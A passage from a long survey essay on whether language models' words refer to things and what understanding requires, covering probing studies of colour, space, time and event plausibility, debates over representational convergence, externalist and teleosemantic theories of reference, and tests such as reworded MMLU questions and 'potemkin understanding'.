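| Compass directions | 30% | 29% | 8% | 13% |
| Colours | 23% | 21% | 11% | under 1% |

GPT-3 did about as well in the rotated worlds as in the true one, so memorised codes can't explain its success. It seems to have used relations it learned from text. But its scores were low, and the marking was generous, since "red" counted as a correct answer for "deep tuscan red". Many of its mistakes were near misses. On average its answers were 96 units from the right colour, compared with 175 for a colour name picked at random. The GPT-2 models did little better than guessing on positions and directions.

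### Places and dates

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) tested whether Llama 2, a family of models from Meta, encodes where places are. They fed the models the names of 39,585 places around the world and trained linear probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude from the models' internal activations. For the largest model, the probe accounted for 91% of the variation in location among places it had not been trained on. The figure was 86% for places in the United States but only 36% for places in New York City, most of which are obscure. A similar probe for dates accounted for 84% of the variation in when historical figures died.

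A probe could get a high score without any map in the model. If the model recorded only which country each place is in, the probe could learn where the countries are and put every place in the middle of its country. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore left out one country at a time while training the probe, then tested it on that country. For each place tested, they measured the percentage of other places that the probe put closer to that place's true location than it put the place itself. Leaving out the country raised this figure from 7% to 16%, compared with 50% for random predictions.

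The probe generally placed the missing countries in the right direction but not in the right position. Gurnee and Tegmark take this as weak evidence that the model has a spatial layout of its own, and that the probe memorises how to convert that layout into latitude and longitude. They acknowledge that overlapping regional labels could produce the same result. If their interpretation is right, Llama 2 resembles GPT-3 in the rotated worlds, because people supply the examples that connect the model's own pattern to actual coordinates.

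### Improbable, impossible and nonsensical events

Maps and colour charts are unusually easy to describe as geometry. In *Is This Just Fantasy?*, Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether models distinguish kinds of events, which are less obviously spatial. For example, chilling a drink with ice is ordinary, with snow is unusual, with fire is impossible, and with "yesterday" is nonsensical.

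The researchers ran matched pairs of such sentences through a model and took the activations at the final full stop. They subtracted one sentence's activations from the other's and averaged the differences over many pairs, which gave a direction for each contrast, such as improbable versus impossible. They then checked which sentence in a new pair lay further along that direction. Brown University's *Do AI language models ‘understand’ the real world?* (2026) reports an accuracy of roughly 85% even for categories as close as improbable and impossible, where guessing would get 50%. The method worked much less reliably in models with fewer than 2 billion weights.

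The directions also reflected people's doubts about whether an event was possible. Lepori and colleagues used them to predict what share of people would call an event possible, and compared these predictions with ones based on the probability the model assigned to the sentence.

| Someone is about to ... | People who said "possible" | Predicted from the directions | Predicted from sentence probability |
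|---|---|---|---|
| stay awake for 5 hours | 100% | 94% | 59% |
| stay awake for 5 days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
| stay awake for 5 years | 5% | 25% | 60% |
| clean a cloud | 5% | 9% | 57% |

*Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, an earlier paper by Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, found that under some conditions every model tested did worse than chance at giving unlikely sentences a higher probability than impossible ones. In one impossible sentence, a car got a parking ticket from "the brake". "Brake" belongs with cars, so a model can give it a high probability even when the event makes no sense. This result is compatible with the last column, because a model's inner states can separate the categories even though its output probabilities also depend on many other things. Lepori and colleagues have some preliminary evidence that models use these directions. When they added the direction for nonsense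 to one model's activations, it continued "Someone fed the child with a" with "smile" instead of "spoon".

Brain scans suggest a limit to how closely a model's pattern of relations resembles a person's. Infobae's *Un estudio con resonancias cerebrales encontró que los chatbots de IA* (2026) describes an experiment in which James Fodor, Carsten Murawski and Shinsuke Suzuki scanned 30 people reading 108 sentences. Some sentences used nearly the same words but swapped the roles. *Human brains track who did what to whom* (Dolan, 2026) illustrates this with "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog". All eight language models treated such sentences as more alike than people did, and the brain scans showed the same difference. The models predicted brain activity better than a method that ignored word order, but clearly worse than one that explicitly encoded who did what to whom.

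The models may still contain information about who did what to whom. Lepori and colleagues' directions reliably separated "The teacher bought the laptop" from "The laptop bought the teacher". The brain-scan comparison used overall similarity, and roles might contribute only a little to that in a language model but much more in a brain. For someone who thinks that meaning is conceptual role, such a gap is a difference in meaning, because what a reader can infer depends largely on who bit whom.

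### Do text and image models converge?

If text reveals the structure of the world, a model trained on text and a model trained on pictures should end up with similar structures. In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed that this happens as models improve, and called the idea the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. They took 1,024 pictures with captions. For each picture, they found the ten others that a vision model placed nearest to it, and the ten whose captions a language model placed nearest to its caption. They scored the similarity of the two models by the share of neighbours that appeared on both lists. Stronger language models scored higher.

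Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, repeated the test with many more pictures to choose from. With 1,024 pictures, one pair of models scored 0.135, meaning that their lists of ten neighbours had between one and two in common on average. With 15 million, the score fell to 0.008. In a small collection, the closest match to a picture of a car may be any other car. In a huge one, the vision model's closest match may be a car in the same pose, while the language model's may be a caption about the same make.

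A score of 0.008 is still thousands of times the score expected by chance. When Koepke and colleagues lengthened the lists in proportion to the collection, so that they always held the nearest 1%, agreement stayed steady. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models also kept much higher scores as the collection grew, between 0.35 and 0.62. The text and image models therefore seem to agree about broad categories but arrange the members of each category differently. Lengthening captions to between 100 and 250 words improved the match, but lengthening them further helped little. Newer language models also stopped following the upward trend when Koepke and colleagues ranked them by reasoning ability.

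Another problem is that some similarity scores rise with network size even when the networks have nothing in common, as Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. Wider networks have more dimensions that can match by chance, and deeper ones give researchers more pairs of layers to pick the best match from. To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled which items went together and measured how much similarity remained. After the correction, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared, but the agreement about which items are neighbours remained.

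Koepke and colleagues reply that in a small collection, "neighbours" are just members of the same broad category, so the remaining agreement is coarse too. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the measures that still show agreement differ from the others in two ways: they cover small regions, and they compare which items are near each other instead of exact distances. It is therefore unclear which difference explains the result.

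The vector spaces of different language models resemble one another much more closely. In 2025 Jha and colleagues trained a translator between such spaces without any examples of the same text in both. They trained it so that a translated vector would resemble real vectors from the other space and, when translated back, would land close to the original. This works only if the two spaces have similar shapes. But the models had all learned from human writing, so the similarity could just as easily reflect how people write as how the world is.

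### Could the pattern fix what words refer to?

Anders Søgaard, a computer scientist who also worked on the colour study, argues that similar structure could be enough for reference. He imagines a radio with a language model and a one-pixel camera. The radio learns from talk shows how colour words are related, and from the camera how colours are related. If the two patterns match and are irregular enough, they will fit together in only one way. The radio could then work out which colour each word stands for without any labelled examples.

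He also tested this idea on BERT and a vision model. He used a few matched words and pictures to calculate a simple mapping from one space to the other, then applied it to new pictures. The right word was among the 100 nearest of 79,059 candidates in 68% of cases, compared with about 0.1% by chance. The result is impressive, but the method required some matched examples, and being among the nearest 100 can mean little more than being in the right category.

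The main objection is that many assignments of objects to words can preserve the same structure. Suppose a learner has read letters about three villages called Dob, Fen and Lup. She now sees three villages from a hill, one with a mill, one with a church and one with a bridge. She could match the names to the villages in six ways, and how many of them fit depends on what she learned from the letters.

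| What the letters say | What she sees | Matches that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Each village is equally far from the other two | The three form a triangle with equal sides | 6 |
| Fen is halfway between Dob and Lup | The church village is halfway between the others | 2 |
| Dob to Fen is 1 mile, Fen to Lup is 2, Dob to Lup is 3 | Mill to church is 1 mile, church to bridge is 2, mill to bridge is 3 | 1 |

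In the first case, she can swap the names freely. In the second, Fen must be the village with the church, but Dob and Lup could be either of the others. Only in the third case, where the distances are uneven, can she match every name to its village.

The rotated worlds in Patel and Pavlick's experiment work the same way. The relations between north, south, east and west allow eight ways to lay them over a real landscape (four rotations, each with a mirror image). GPT-3's success in the rotated worlds suggests that its knowledge of those relations didn't tie it to the true layout. Two examples, such as north and east, would show which of the eight was in use.

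Søgaard's supporters can answer that real language is far less symmetrical than the four compass points. Text also links north with cold and east with sunrise, so anyone who rotated the directions would have to reassign those words as well. Colour is also asymmetrical, because a vivid yellow is much lighter than a vivid blue. The mathematicians Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi proved in 1963 that almost all large networks have no symmetry. With thousands of words and many kinds of relation, there may be only one assignment that fits exactly.

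The evidence does not support an exact fit, however. Suppose 1,000 words fall into 100 groups of ten, and the two structures agree on each word's group but not on any detail within the groups. Matching all 1,000 words from scratch would take about 8,500 bits of information. The groups provide roughly three-quarters of that, but the remaining 2,200 bits would have to come from elsewhere. If Koepke and colleagues are right about how coarse the agreement is, present models may be in a similar position.

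A deeper version of the objection applies even when the structure is irregular. The mathematician Max Newman raised it in 1928 against Bertrand Russell, who held that we know little more than the structure of the physical world. Newman pointed out that if any relation may count, any collection with enough members has the required structure. In 1981 the philosopher Hilary Putnam made a related argument about language, that we could reassign words to different objects without changing which sentences are true.

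In the third case above, suppose the learner wrongly takes Dob to be the village with the bridge, Fen the one with the mill, and Lup the one with the church. The letters' statements about distance are then false if "mile" has its ordinary meaning. But she could take "1 mile" to mean three miles, "2 miles" to mean one mile, and "3 miles" to mean two miles, which makes those statements true again. If the letters also state that 1 mile is shorter than 2, she can reinterpret "shorter". The uneven distances helped only because we assumed that "mile" already meant a mile.

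One reply, associated with the philosopher David Lewis, is that words refer to natural properties and relations where possible, and that distance is more natural than this scrambled substitute. Many philosophers find that plausible, but it adds a rule about reference that isn't part of the structure. *Structure and Categoricity* (2015) discusses another reply, drawn from debates about mathematics, that we can state what the words of our language refer to only by using that language. A speaker can always say that "Dob" refers to Dob. But a language model can produce that sentence too, so the sentence can't settle whether the model's word refers to anything.

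Søgaard's radio avoids the scrambled interpretations in another way. It calculates the distances between words and the distances between camera readings and compares them, so nobody can decide afterwards that "near" means something else. But the camera readings are connected to colours because light causes them, not because of their structure, and matching words to readings can only extend that existing connection to the words.

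A text-only model receives no images, and the mapping from its vectors to pictures exists only once a researcher calculates it. If grounding can't depend on an outside interpreter, the possibility of such a mapping may not be enough. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2023) accepts that models can learn inferences and other connections between words, but says that inferences alone don't determine what words refer to. It suggests that the history of a word's use in a community of speakers could connect a model's words to things, even if the relations between those words fitted many different worlds.

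## How a text-trained model's words could refer to things

A learner who knows only how the names Dob, Fen and Lup relate to one another may be unable to tell which village is which. But the people who wrote the letters knew, and they used "Dob" to refer to one particular village. If a word keeps its reference when it passes from one user to the next, a reader can use "Dob" to refer to that village without knowing which one it is. Some philosophers think a language model's words could refer to things in this way. Others ask whether training has given the model's inner states the function of tracking things in the world.

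### A name with a history

In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, the philosopher Matthew Mandelkern and the linguist Tal Linzen imagine a picnic where ants crawling through the sand form a pattern that looks like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Meanwhile, a text message with the same words arrives from Luke, who is taking a logic class. All he has ever heard about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano is this claim, which he just read in a one-sentence article. The ants haven't said anything, but Luke has said something false about Peano, since Kurt Gödel proved the result.

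Luke's word refers to Peano, even though nothing Luke knows singles Peano out. His only real belief about the man is actually true of Gödel. An older theory held that a name refers to whoever best fits the speaker's beliefs, which would make Luke's message a true statement about Gödel. Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam argued against that theory in the 1970s. They held that reference depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head, a view philosophers call externalism. Somebody gave Peano his name, and it passed from speaker to speaker until it reached Luke.

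Putnam extended the point to ordinary nouns. Many English speakers can't tell an elm from a beech, but if one of them points at an elm and calls it a beech, they have made a mistake. Their word refers to beeches because they defer to people who know trees, and because earlier speakers used it for beeches. Putnam also imagined a planet just like Earth except that its rivers contain a different chemical, XYZ, which looks and behaves like water. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on both planets would have had the same beliefs about what they called "water". But their words would have referred to different liquids, because each group had learned the word around a different liquid.

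Mandelkern and Linzen apply this to language models. A model's training data consists of strings, but the strings have histories that connect them to things. On the externalist view, those histories can help determine what the model's words refer to even if the model has no access to them. Suppose a model learns from the same article as Luke and produces the same false sentence. Whether its "Peano" refers to Peano then depends on whether the model belongs to the chain of users. It need not have met Peano or know anything true about him. Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to have proved that the model belongs to the chain, but they think current chatbots look more like Luke than like the ants, because chatbots take part in apparently normal conversations.

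They also imagine Izzy, who has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth. His only contact with the outside world is a screen that displays text and responds to his brainwaves. He somehow learns to use it, and one day writes "Get me out of here!" Most people would accept that Izzy has joined their linguistic community and that his "Peano" refers to Peano. The example is persuasive, though perhaps partly because we already assume that humans have thoughts to express.

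If externalism is right, Newman's and Putnam's scrambled interpretations matter much less. They show that a learner can't discover what words refer to from structure alone, but under externalism a speaker's words can refer without the speaker having discovered what they refer to, as Luke's do.

### Does the chain need an intention?

A name's reference can change when the name passes from one speaker to another. In Kripke's example, someone hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark. To exclude such cases, Kripke required that people who learn a name intend to use it with the same reference as the person they heard it from. Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, cites this condition against Mandelkern and Linzen. If a speaker needs this intention to inherit a name's reference, a system with no intentions can't inherit it.

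But the condition can't require much. Mandelkern and Linzen point out that Luke would have liked to refer to whoever proved the theorem, but he referred to Peano anyway. Speakers also don't have to think explicitly about how their community uses a name, since small children refer to things without doing so. So the condition amounts to something like an implicit readiness to use the word as others do. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a language model can have this readiness. *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* argues that models lack the right intentions and that deference to other speakers can't replace them.

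The philosopher Steffen Koch thinks that the intention is replaceable. He argued in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* (2025) that a model can inherit reference from its training data, and he defends the argument in *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?*. People need an intention because they are free to change what a name stands for. Koch thinks a model lacks that freedom because its developers built it to use words as its training texts do, so it can't decide to name an aardvark "Napoleon". Its design therefore provides the continuity that intentions provide in people.

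Mitchell Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning (Reply to Koch)* (2025), objects that models don't use words just as people do, since they calculate with vectors and a text-only model can't look at a beach ball and describe it as red. Koch replies that the chain never required speakers to share a mechanism or to recognise what they refer to. This seems right, since Luke could refer to Peano without being able to recognise him. Green prefers a simpler account, in which words keep their usual meaning whenever someone, or something, produces them in a way that is sensitive to grammar. When someone recites the Swahili sentence "Mbwa anabweka" without understanding it, "mbwa" still refers to dogs. Koch answers that the reciter at least intends to produce Swahili, whereas a cough that happens to sound like "go" isn't the English word.

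A different weakness of Koch's account is that very simple programs also satisfy it. One such program picks each word according to how often it followed the previous word in a collection of books. Its programmer built it to reuse words as the books do, and it can't rename anything either. Søgaard (2025) makes a similar point against externalists in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?* A model that had learned only that capital letters tend to follow full stops would have the same causal connection to its training data as a much better model.

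An externalist can accept this, since a photocopy of Luke's article also contains a name that refers to Peano. But if reference is that easy to achieve, it is poor evidence that a system has grasped anything. The inheritance argument counters the claim that a model's words can't refer, but it doesn't distinguish a good model from a word-counting program.

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, discuss the idea that a model's text gets its meaning from human text, as the books in a library do. On this view, the model copies words from its data and arranges them in ways that are sensitive to whether the result is intelligible. New names are hard to explain this way. If a model finds a recurring fault in a program and makes up a nickname for it, nobody has used the nickname for that fault before, so its reference can't come from earlier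 use. If the nickname does refer to the fault, explaining how requires more than the library comparison, perhaps including attitudes of the model's own.

*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* rejects Koch's chain, arguing that it doesn't connect a model's names to human communication, but holds that the model's outputs can still have meaning and be true or false.

### Water, oxygen and the limits of history

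Ostertag also doubts that history alone can determine reference, even for people. History seems to explain why "water" refers to H₂O and not to XYZ, since people learned the word around H₂O and never around XYZ. But every sample that anyone ever called "water" also contained oxygen, so history doesn't explain why the word refers to H₂O and not to oxygen.

Deferring to experts doesn't obviously help, because chemists don't reserve "water" for pure H₂O. A chemist who asks for more warm water to heat a flask will accept water with the usual impurities, but means something stricter when making the same request during an isotope-sensitive experiment. Ordinary speakers would have to defer to the right class of expert uses, and it is hard to explain how they do so without mentioning what they have in mind.

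This is a good objection to the claim that reference depends only on history. It is weaker against the claim that models inherit reference, because people have already somehow settled that "water" refers to the liquid and not to one of its elements, and a model that joins the chain doesn't have to settle it again. Ostertag accepts that models' words could in principle refer if models have the right intentions or if reference doesn't require deference, but doubts that either condition holds.

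In *On the referential capacity of language models*, Giosuè Baggio and Elliot Murphy object to the externalist argument as internalists, who explain meaning by what goes on in speakers' minds. They accept that it matters whether a model's words refer. If "Peano" in a machine-written biography referred to nobody, readers couldn't call the biography wrong for saying he taught in Bologna. Baggio and Murphy also grant that the externalist argument works for a limited class of words, mainly proper names and terms for natural kinds.

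The chain-of-uses account fits other words badly. It is unclear what a chain of uses for "democracy" or "love" would lead back to, other than people's concepts. "Here" and "now" refer to the speaker's place and time, and a language model isn't anywhere in the relevant sense. Who "us" refers to depends on who the speaker has in mind. These examples narrow the externalist's conclusion but don't refute it. It still covers much of what people ask chatbots about, such as historical figures, cities, diseases and animals.

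Baggio and Murphy object more fundamentally that people refer by using words, and the words themselves never refer to anything. Luke's message and the ants' trail give a reader the same marks, and the difference lies in what Luke meant and what the reader thinks he meant. They ask whether anyone would find it philosophically interesting if a model learned from photographs of ant trails that happened to spell English sentences, and became as fluent as one trained on Wikipedia. They consider the answer obvious, but externalists would give the same answer and can explain it. The two models could have learned identical patterns, but the ant-trail model would lack a connection to people who used "Peano" to refer to Peano.

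A word can refer to something even if its parts don't. Luke typed "Peano" one letter at a time, and those letters don't refer to anything. So it matters little that, as Baggio and Murphy point out, GPT-4 splits "motionlessness" into "motion" and "lessness", and such fragments have no history of referring to anything.

### Five kinds of grounding

The inheritance argument concerns the words a model produces. In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), the philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière ask whether a model's inner states can also be about the world and, if so, whether that depends on human interpreters. This is Harnad's problem applied to vectors instead of symbols.

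They first separate five things that people call grounding. As the physicist Joo Yull Rhee summarises them in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, they differ in what they connect:

| Kind of grounding | What it connects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Referential | A representation and what it represents | "Coconut" and coconuts |
| Sensorimotor | Words or concepts and sensing or acting | "Coconut" and the feel of a husk |
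| Relational | Words and other words | "Coconut" and "palm" |
| Communicative | The understanding of people in a conversation | A diner and a waiter agree which dish they mean |
| Epistemic | Words and stored knowledge | "Coconut" and an entry in a plant database |

Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that only referential grounding is essential to the problem. Connecting a model to a plant database, for instance, does not explain what makes the database about plants. They also deny that reference requires sensorimotor grounding. People can think about quarks and ancient cities, which they know only through books, diagrams and instruments.

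Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a camera or a body isn't enough either. A model that processes photographs might represent only patterns of pixels. If engineers attach a language model to a robot only to translate spoken requests into commands for a separate controller, the robot's movements don't give the language model any new ability to refer to things. By contrast, some recent systems, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, learn from images, language and records of bodily movement together. On the Brains Blog, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that training keeps at least some of these systems' states because they help the robot choose actions that have the right effects.

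### Information and function

Coelho Mollo and Millière propose two conditions for referential grounding:

1. The state carries information about something in the world, though perhaps through a long and indirect chain of causes.
2. Evolution, learning or training selected the state because carrying that information helped the system.

The first condition is too weak on its own. Tree rings carry information about past rainfall, since trees grow less in dry years. But if beetles stripped a tree's leaves one summer and caused it to grow a thin ring, the ring wouldn't be *wrong* about the weather, because recording the weather was never its function.

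The second condition makes error possible. Cells in a frog's visual system respond to small, dark, moving things and trigger a snap of the tongue. Evolution kept those cells because the things were usually insects. If a frog snaps at a lead pellet, we can say the cells misrepresented it as food. Likewise, when the taxi network's activations encode the wrong intersection, that is an error only if their function is to track the taxi. Philosophers call such theories teleosemantics, from the Greek word for purpose.

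A text-only model plausibly meets the first condition. People see coconuts, eat them and write about them, so the text carries information about coconuts, and a model trained on it can carry some of that information. For the second condition, Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on fine-tuning. They also argue, more tentatively, that training on prediction alone may sometimes be enough.

Coelho Mollo and Millière don't claim that a system that meets both conditions has a mind or understands language. Wojciech Kryszak, a reader of the blog post, objects that engineers also choose the inner states of a simple industrial controller because those states guide successful behaviour. Coelho Mollo and Millière could agree that a controller has states about an oven's temperature, since they are explaining what representation requires, and a very simple device might meet those requirements.

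### What a state is for when training rewards only prediction

A sceptic can say that pretraining kept each inner state because it helped predict tokens, so its only function is to predict tokens, no matter what it tracks.

The same reasoning would imply that hearts aren't for pumping blood, because natural selection kept hearts only because animals with hearts left more descendants. But hearts help animals survive and reproduce *by* pumping blood. Biologists therefore count pumping as the heart's function, but not the thumping noise it also makes, which contributes nothing. Similarly, a state in a model might lower the model's loss by tracking something in the world. Tracking that thing would then be the state's function, and lower loss would be the benefit.

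The sceptic's inference therefore fails, but someone still has to show that particular states lower the loss by tracking the world. The Othello network is a good candidate, because it uses its encoding of the board to predict legal moves. It is hard to explain why training produced that encoding unless we mention the positions of the discs. Coelho Mollo and Millière think the argument from prediction is most plausible in such formally constrained domains.

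It is less clear how far this applies beyond games. Li and colleagues trained their Othello network on random legal moves, so there were no actual discs or boards for it to track. Its activations track an abstract position determined by the moves. Tracking that position is more than tracking a pattern of tokens, but it isn't much like referring to a physical object such as a coconut.

Ordinary text adds a further difficulty because what writers say can differ from the facts. Suppose 100 students write essays about the theorem that arithmetic is incomplete. Ninety credit Gödel and ten credit Peano, and each student names the same man at the beginning and at the end. One network has a state that tracks who proved the theorem, and it always gives Gödel a probability of 0.99 and Peano 0.01. Another has a state that tracks whom the student credited, and it gives that man a probability of 0.99.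 On the final name, the first network's average penalty is 0.68 bits, and the second's is about 0.01. Training will therefore favour the state that tracks whom the student credited, even when the student is wrong.

The heart example shows that a state can have a function more specific than predicting tokens, but not whether that function is to track the facts or to track what people believe. Frogs raise a similar puzzle, since their cells respond to both insects and dark specks. A common answer is that the cells are for detecting insects, because specks don't feed frogs. Applied to the essays, the same test suggests that the state's function is to track what the student believes, because that determines the next name, and the truth matters only to the extent that students have got it right.

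Even so, a state that tracks what students believe is about something beyond the text. Some text depends much less on opinion. The figures in a tide table follow the motions of the moon and sun, and a program's printed output follows what the program computes. A state that reliably predicted these would have to track something very close to the facts. The case that prediction alone can produce reference is therefore strongest where the facts largely determine the text.

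### Whose success counts?

Fine-tuning changes what training rewards, because developers want chatbots to be helpful, harmless and accurate. When accuracy is the standard, training rewards states that track who really proved the theorem rather than those that repeat a confused student's mistake. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that states that help a model give true answers persist through fine-tuning because of the information they carry about the world. For this reason, they consider the argument from fine-tuning their most straightforward.

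Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, replies that a teleosemantic account of chatbots depends on the people who rate the answers for its connection to the world. Teleosemantics became credible as an account of animals that had to find food and escape predators. A frog that persistently mistakes pellets for insects starves, whatever anyone thinks of its performance. A chatbot succeeds when its language satisfies people, who are the ones in touch with the world. Cojocariu concludes that the theory loses its explanatory force when the standard of success is good language.

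The objection is strong where raters are the only judges. A rater who believes that Peano proved the theorem will reward an answer that says so, which makes fine-tuning look rather like the student essays. Raters who check their facts reduce the problem, but the model's success still depends on what they conclude. Cojocariu's argument has less force when developers reward a model for code that passes its tests, because a computer runs the code and a persuasive explanation won't make it work. States that track what the code does then help the model because of what happens when the code runs. But this applies only to tasks whose results a program can check, and it would be hard to devise such a test for most statements about coconuts or Peano.

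Søgaard raises a different problem for the view that fine-tuning makes a model's words refer to things. Suppose a base model is already so good at dialogue that fine-tuning leaves every weight unchanged. On that view, the fine-tuned model would refer to things and the base model would not, although they are identical. Søgaard finds it absurd that, if people then made thousands of copies of both, some would have meaningful states and others wouldn't, and nobody could tell which by examining them.

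Externalists already accept similar results, though. In Putnam's thought experiment, people on two planets have the same beliefs, but their words refer to different liquids. Similarly, a perfect forgery of a banknote isn't money, because of where it came from. Coelho Mollo and Millière can also weaken the objection by arguing that pretraining gives some states functions before fine-tuning starts. But the copies do show a drawback of explaining meaning by history. Two identical models will always behave alike, so the difference in what their states are about can't help predict what either will do.

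Søgaard would combine the approaches, since world models inside a network may fix what colour words refer to, while names depend more on chains of communication. He also notes that "function" is ambiguous for language models. During training, a formula scores their predictions, but developers then choose which models to keep based on what they can do. If that choice also counts as selection, models are selected for other abilities as well as prediction.

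Coelho Mollo and Millière add that a model's states might have content that matches no human concept. A model's training differs so much from a human life that the model may track features of the world that help it predict text but that people have never needed to name. Researchers who look only for human categories could then miss much of what the states are about.

### Borrowed meaning

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, argue that language models get round the grounding problem instead of solving it, by using content that people have already grounded. They compare two ways for a person to answer a question. In the first, a well-informed person consults reliable sources and interprets them. In the second, the person prompts a model and interprets its output. If h stands for the person's situation, including what they already know and what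 they want to find out, the model's answer is sound when

P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h)

where P_AI(h) is the set of claims that the person takes from the model's output, and P_human(h) is the set that they could have drawn from the sources. If the sources support only Gödel's authorship and the output credits Peano, the answer fails the test, and Floridi and colleagues classify it as a hallucination. They also give people a further connection to the world, through experience, which the model doesn't have.

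This is a clear account of when an answer deserves trust. It doesn't by itself show that the output is meaningless until somebody reads it, because the framework is based on the assumption that interpretation is the reader's task, which inheritance theorists dispute.

Meaning can be "borrowed" in two senses. A road map's meaning depends on its readers. Luke learned the name "Peano" from other people, but his message is about Peano even if it never arrives. Nearly everybody's words are borrowed in Luke's sense, so the sceptic needs to show that a model's words are like the map. The strongest reason for thinking so is still that the model lacks intentions.

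Rhee accepts that any reference in a language model would be derivative, but thinks that a chain of uses explains too little about how such reference works. In *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, he argues that reference involves a "referential profile" rather than a single hook between a word and an object. This profile is a set of descriptions, memories, perceptions, inferences, feelings and habits of correction that lets people settle on the same thing. We can't inspect the link between another person's word and its object, so we judge whether they mean Paris by how they use the word, which distinctions they draw and whether they accept corrections.

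On Rhee's account, human contact with the world shapes language, and training turns the resulting patterns into weights and activations. A model can therefore distinguish Paris, France from Paris, Texas, even though it has no memories of either. This ability separates a capable model from the word-counting program, while the chain alone could not. But a model's profile of Sherlock Holmes, who never existed, can be just as detailed, so a profile's history is still needed to determine whether it refers to something real.

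Gubelmann, who locates meaning in shared norms of use, thinks that none of this is necessary, because a model can learn those norms from the patterns they leave in text. He also objects to Coelho Mollo and Millière that Harnad's problem arose for theories in which the mind manipulates symbols in an inner language, and he sees no reason to think that a neural network has one. He acknowledges that he would have to reconsider if researchers found good evidence of such a language.

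Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument doesn't seem to require an inner language, however. A frog probably has none, and it still makes sense to ask whether its cells are for detecting insects. The norms Gubelmann describes also extend beyond text. English speakers expect one another to call lavender things "lavender" when they see them, and a text-only model, like the octopus before it comes ashore, can't do that.

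## From representing to understanding

A frog's visual cells can represent insects even though the frog understands very little about insects. It can't use those cells to work out why insects disappear in winter. A system can therefore represent something without understanding it, and philosophers and scientists disagree about what else understanding requires. The table lists the main proposed requirements, using melting ice as the example.

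| Requirement | Example | Can behaviour test it? |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible use | Predicting what will happen to an ice sculpture in a greenhouse | Yes, if the case is really new |
| Consistency | Giving compatible answers to "Does heat melt ice?" and "Can ice survive in a hot oven?" | Yes |
| Explanation | Saying why salt clears ice from a road | Partly, because a system may have memorised the explanation |
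| Beliefs and intentions | Believing that the ice will melt, and saying so to warn someone | Partly, because different inner states can produce the same words |
| A body or experience | Having held ice and felt the cold | Only what the system senses and does, not whether it feels anything |

Few people insist on all five. Someone who thinks meaning is conceptual role may ask only for flexible use, consistency and explanation, while Searle would not have thought any amount of good behaviour was enough.

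Even the behavioural tests need careful interpretation. Millière and Buckner apply a distinction from cognitive science between performance, how a system does on a test, and competence, the ability the test is meant to measure. A student can perform well without competence by memorising last year's answers, or have competence but perform badly because they ran out of time.

### New problems in mathematics

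The best evidence of flexible use comes from previously unsolved problems. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that the mathematician Paul Erdős made in 1946, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder reported that month. The conjecture is about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Four points, for example, can have five such pairs if they form two equilateral triangles that share a side. Erdős thought that for large numbers of points, the maximum number of pairs grows only slightly faster than the number of points. The model showed that some arrangements have more pairs than he conjectured.

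The model can't have copied the disproof, because none existed. It could draw on published techniques, but so could every mathematician who had tried the problem. A long proof is also hard to produce by fluency alone, since one false step can ruin it.

The result is much weaker evidence about what predicting text can do by itself. According to Millière and Buckner, the most advanced models go through an extra stage of post-training that teaches them to write out reasoning before they answer. Developers also reward models for solutions that a program can check. A model trained this way has learned from its own successes and failures as well as from human writing.

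The written reasoning is weaker evidence of understanding than the proof. Millière and Buckner cite experiments in which the validity of a model's written steps had surprisingly little to do with whether its final answer was right. Some models did better after training on steps that made no sense.

There is evidence that models rely partly on wording they have seen before when they answer familiar kinds of question. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reworded questions from MMLU, a widely used test of academic and professional knowledge. Six models' accuracy fell by an average of 7.0 percentage points overall, and by 19.8 points in law and in ethics. Rewording shouldn't have that much effect on someone who understood the questions. But an average loss of 7 points suggests that most of the models' correct answers didn't depend on the exact wording.

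### Defining a concept and misusing it

Teachers often test whether a student understands a concept by asking for a definition. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues argue that this works for people because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will make the same mistake when defining a haiku and when writing one, so a single question can reveal it.

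To make this precise, they let X be the set of all strings relevant to a concept, such as definitions and examples. An interpretation f labels each string 1 if it is a valid use of the concept and 0 if it isn't. The correct interpretation is f\*, and F_h is the set of interpretations that people might hold. A set of questions S is a *keystone* if it is a smallest set for which

if f ∈ F_h and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*

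A person who gets these questions right must understand the concept. But a language model might have an interpretation outside F_h, such as one that gives the correct definition of a haiku but accepts any short poem as an example. It would pass the keystone and still misunderstand the concept. Mancoridis and colleagues call this "potemkin understanding", after the fake villages that were supposed to look prosperous from a distance.

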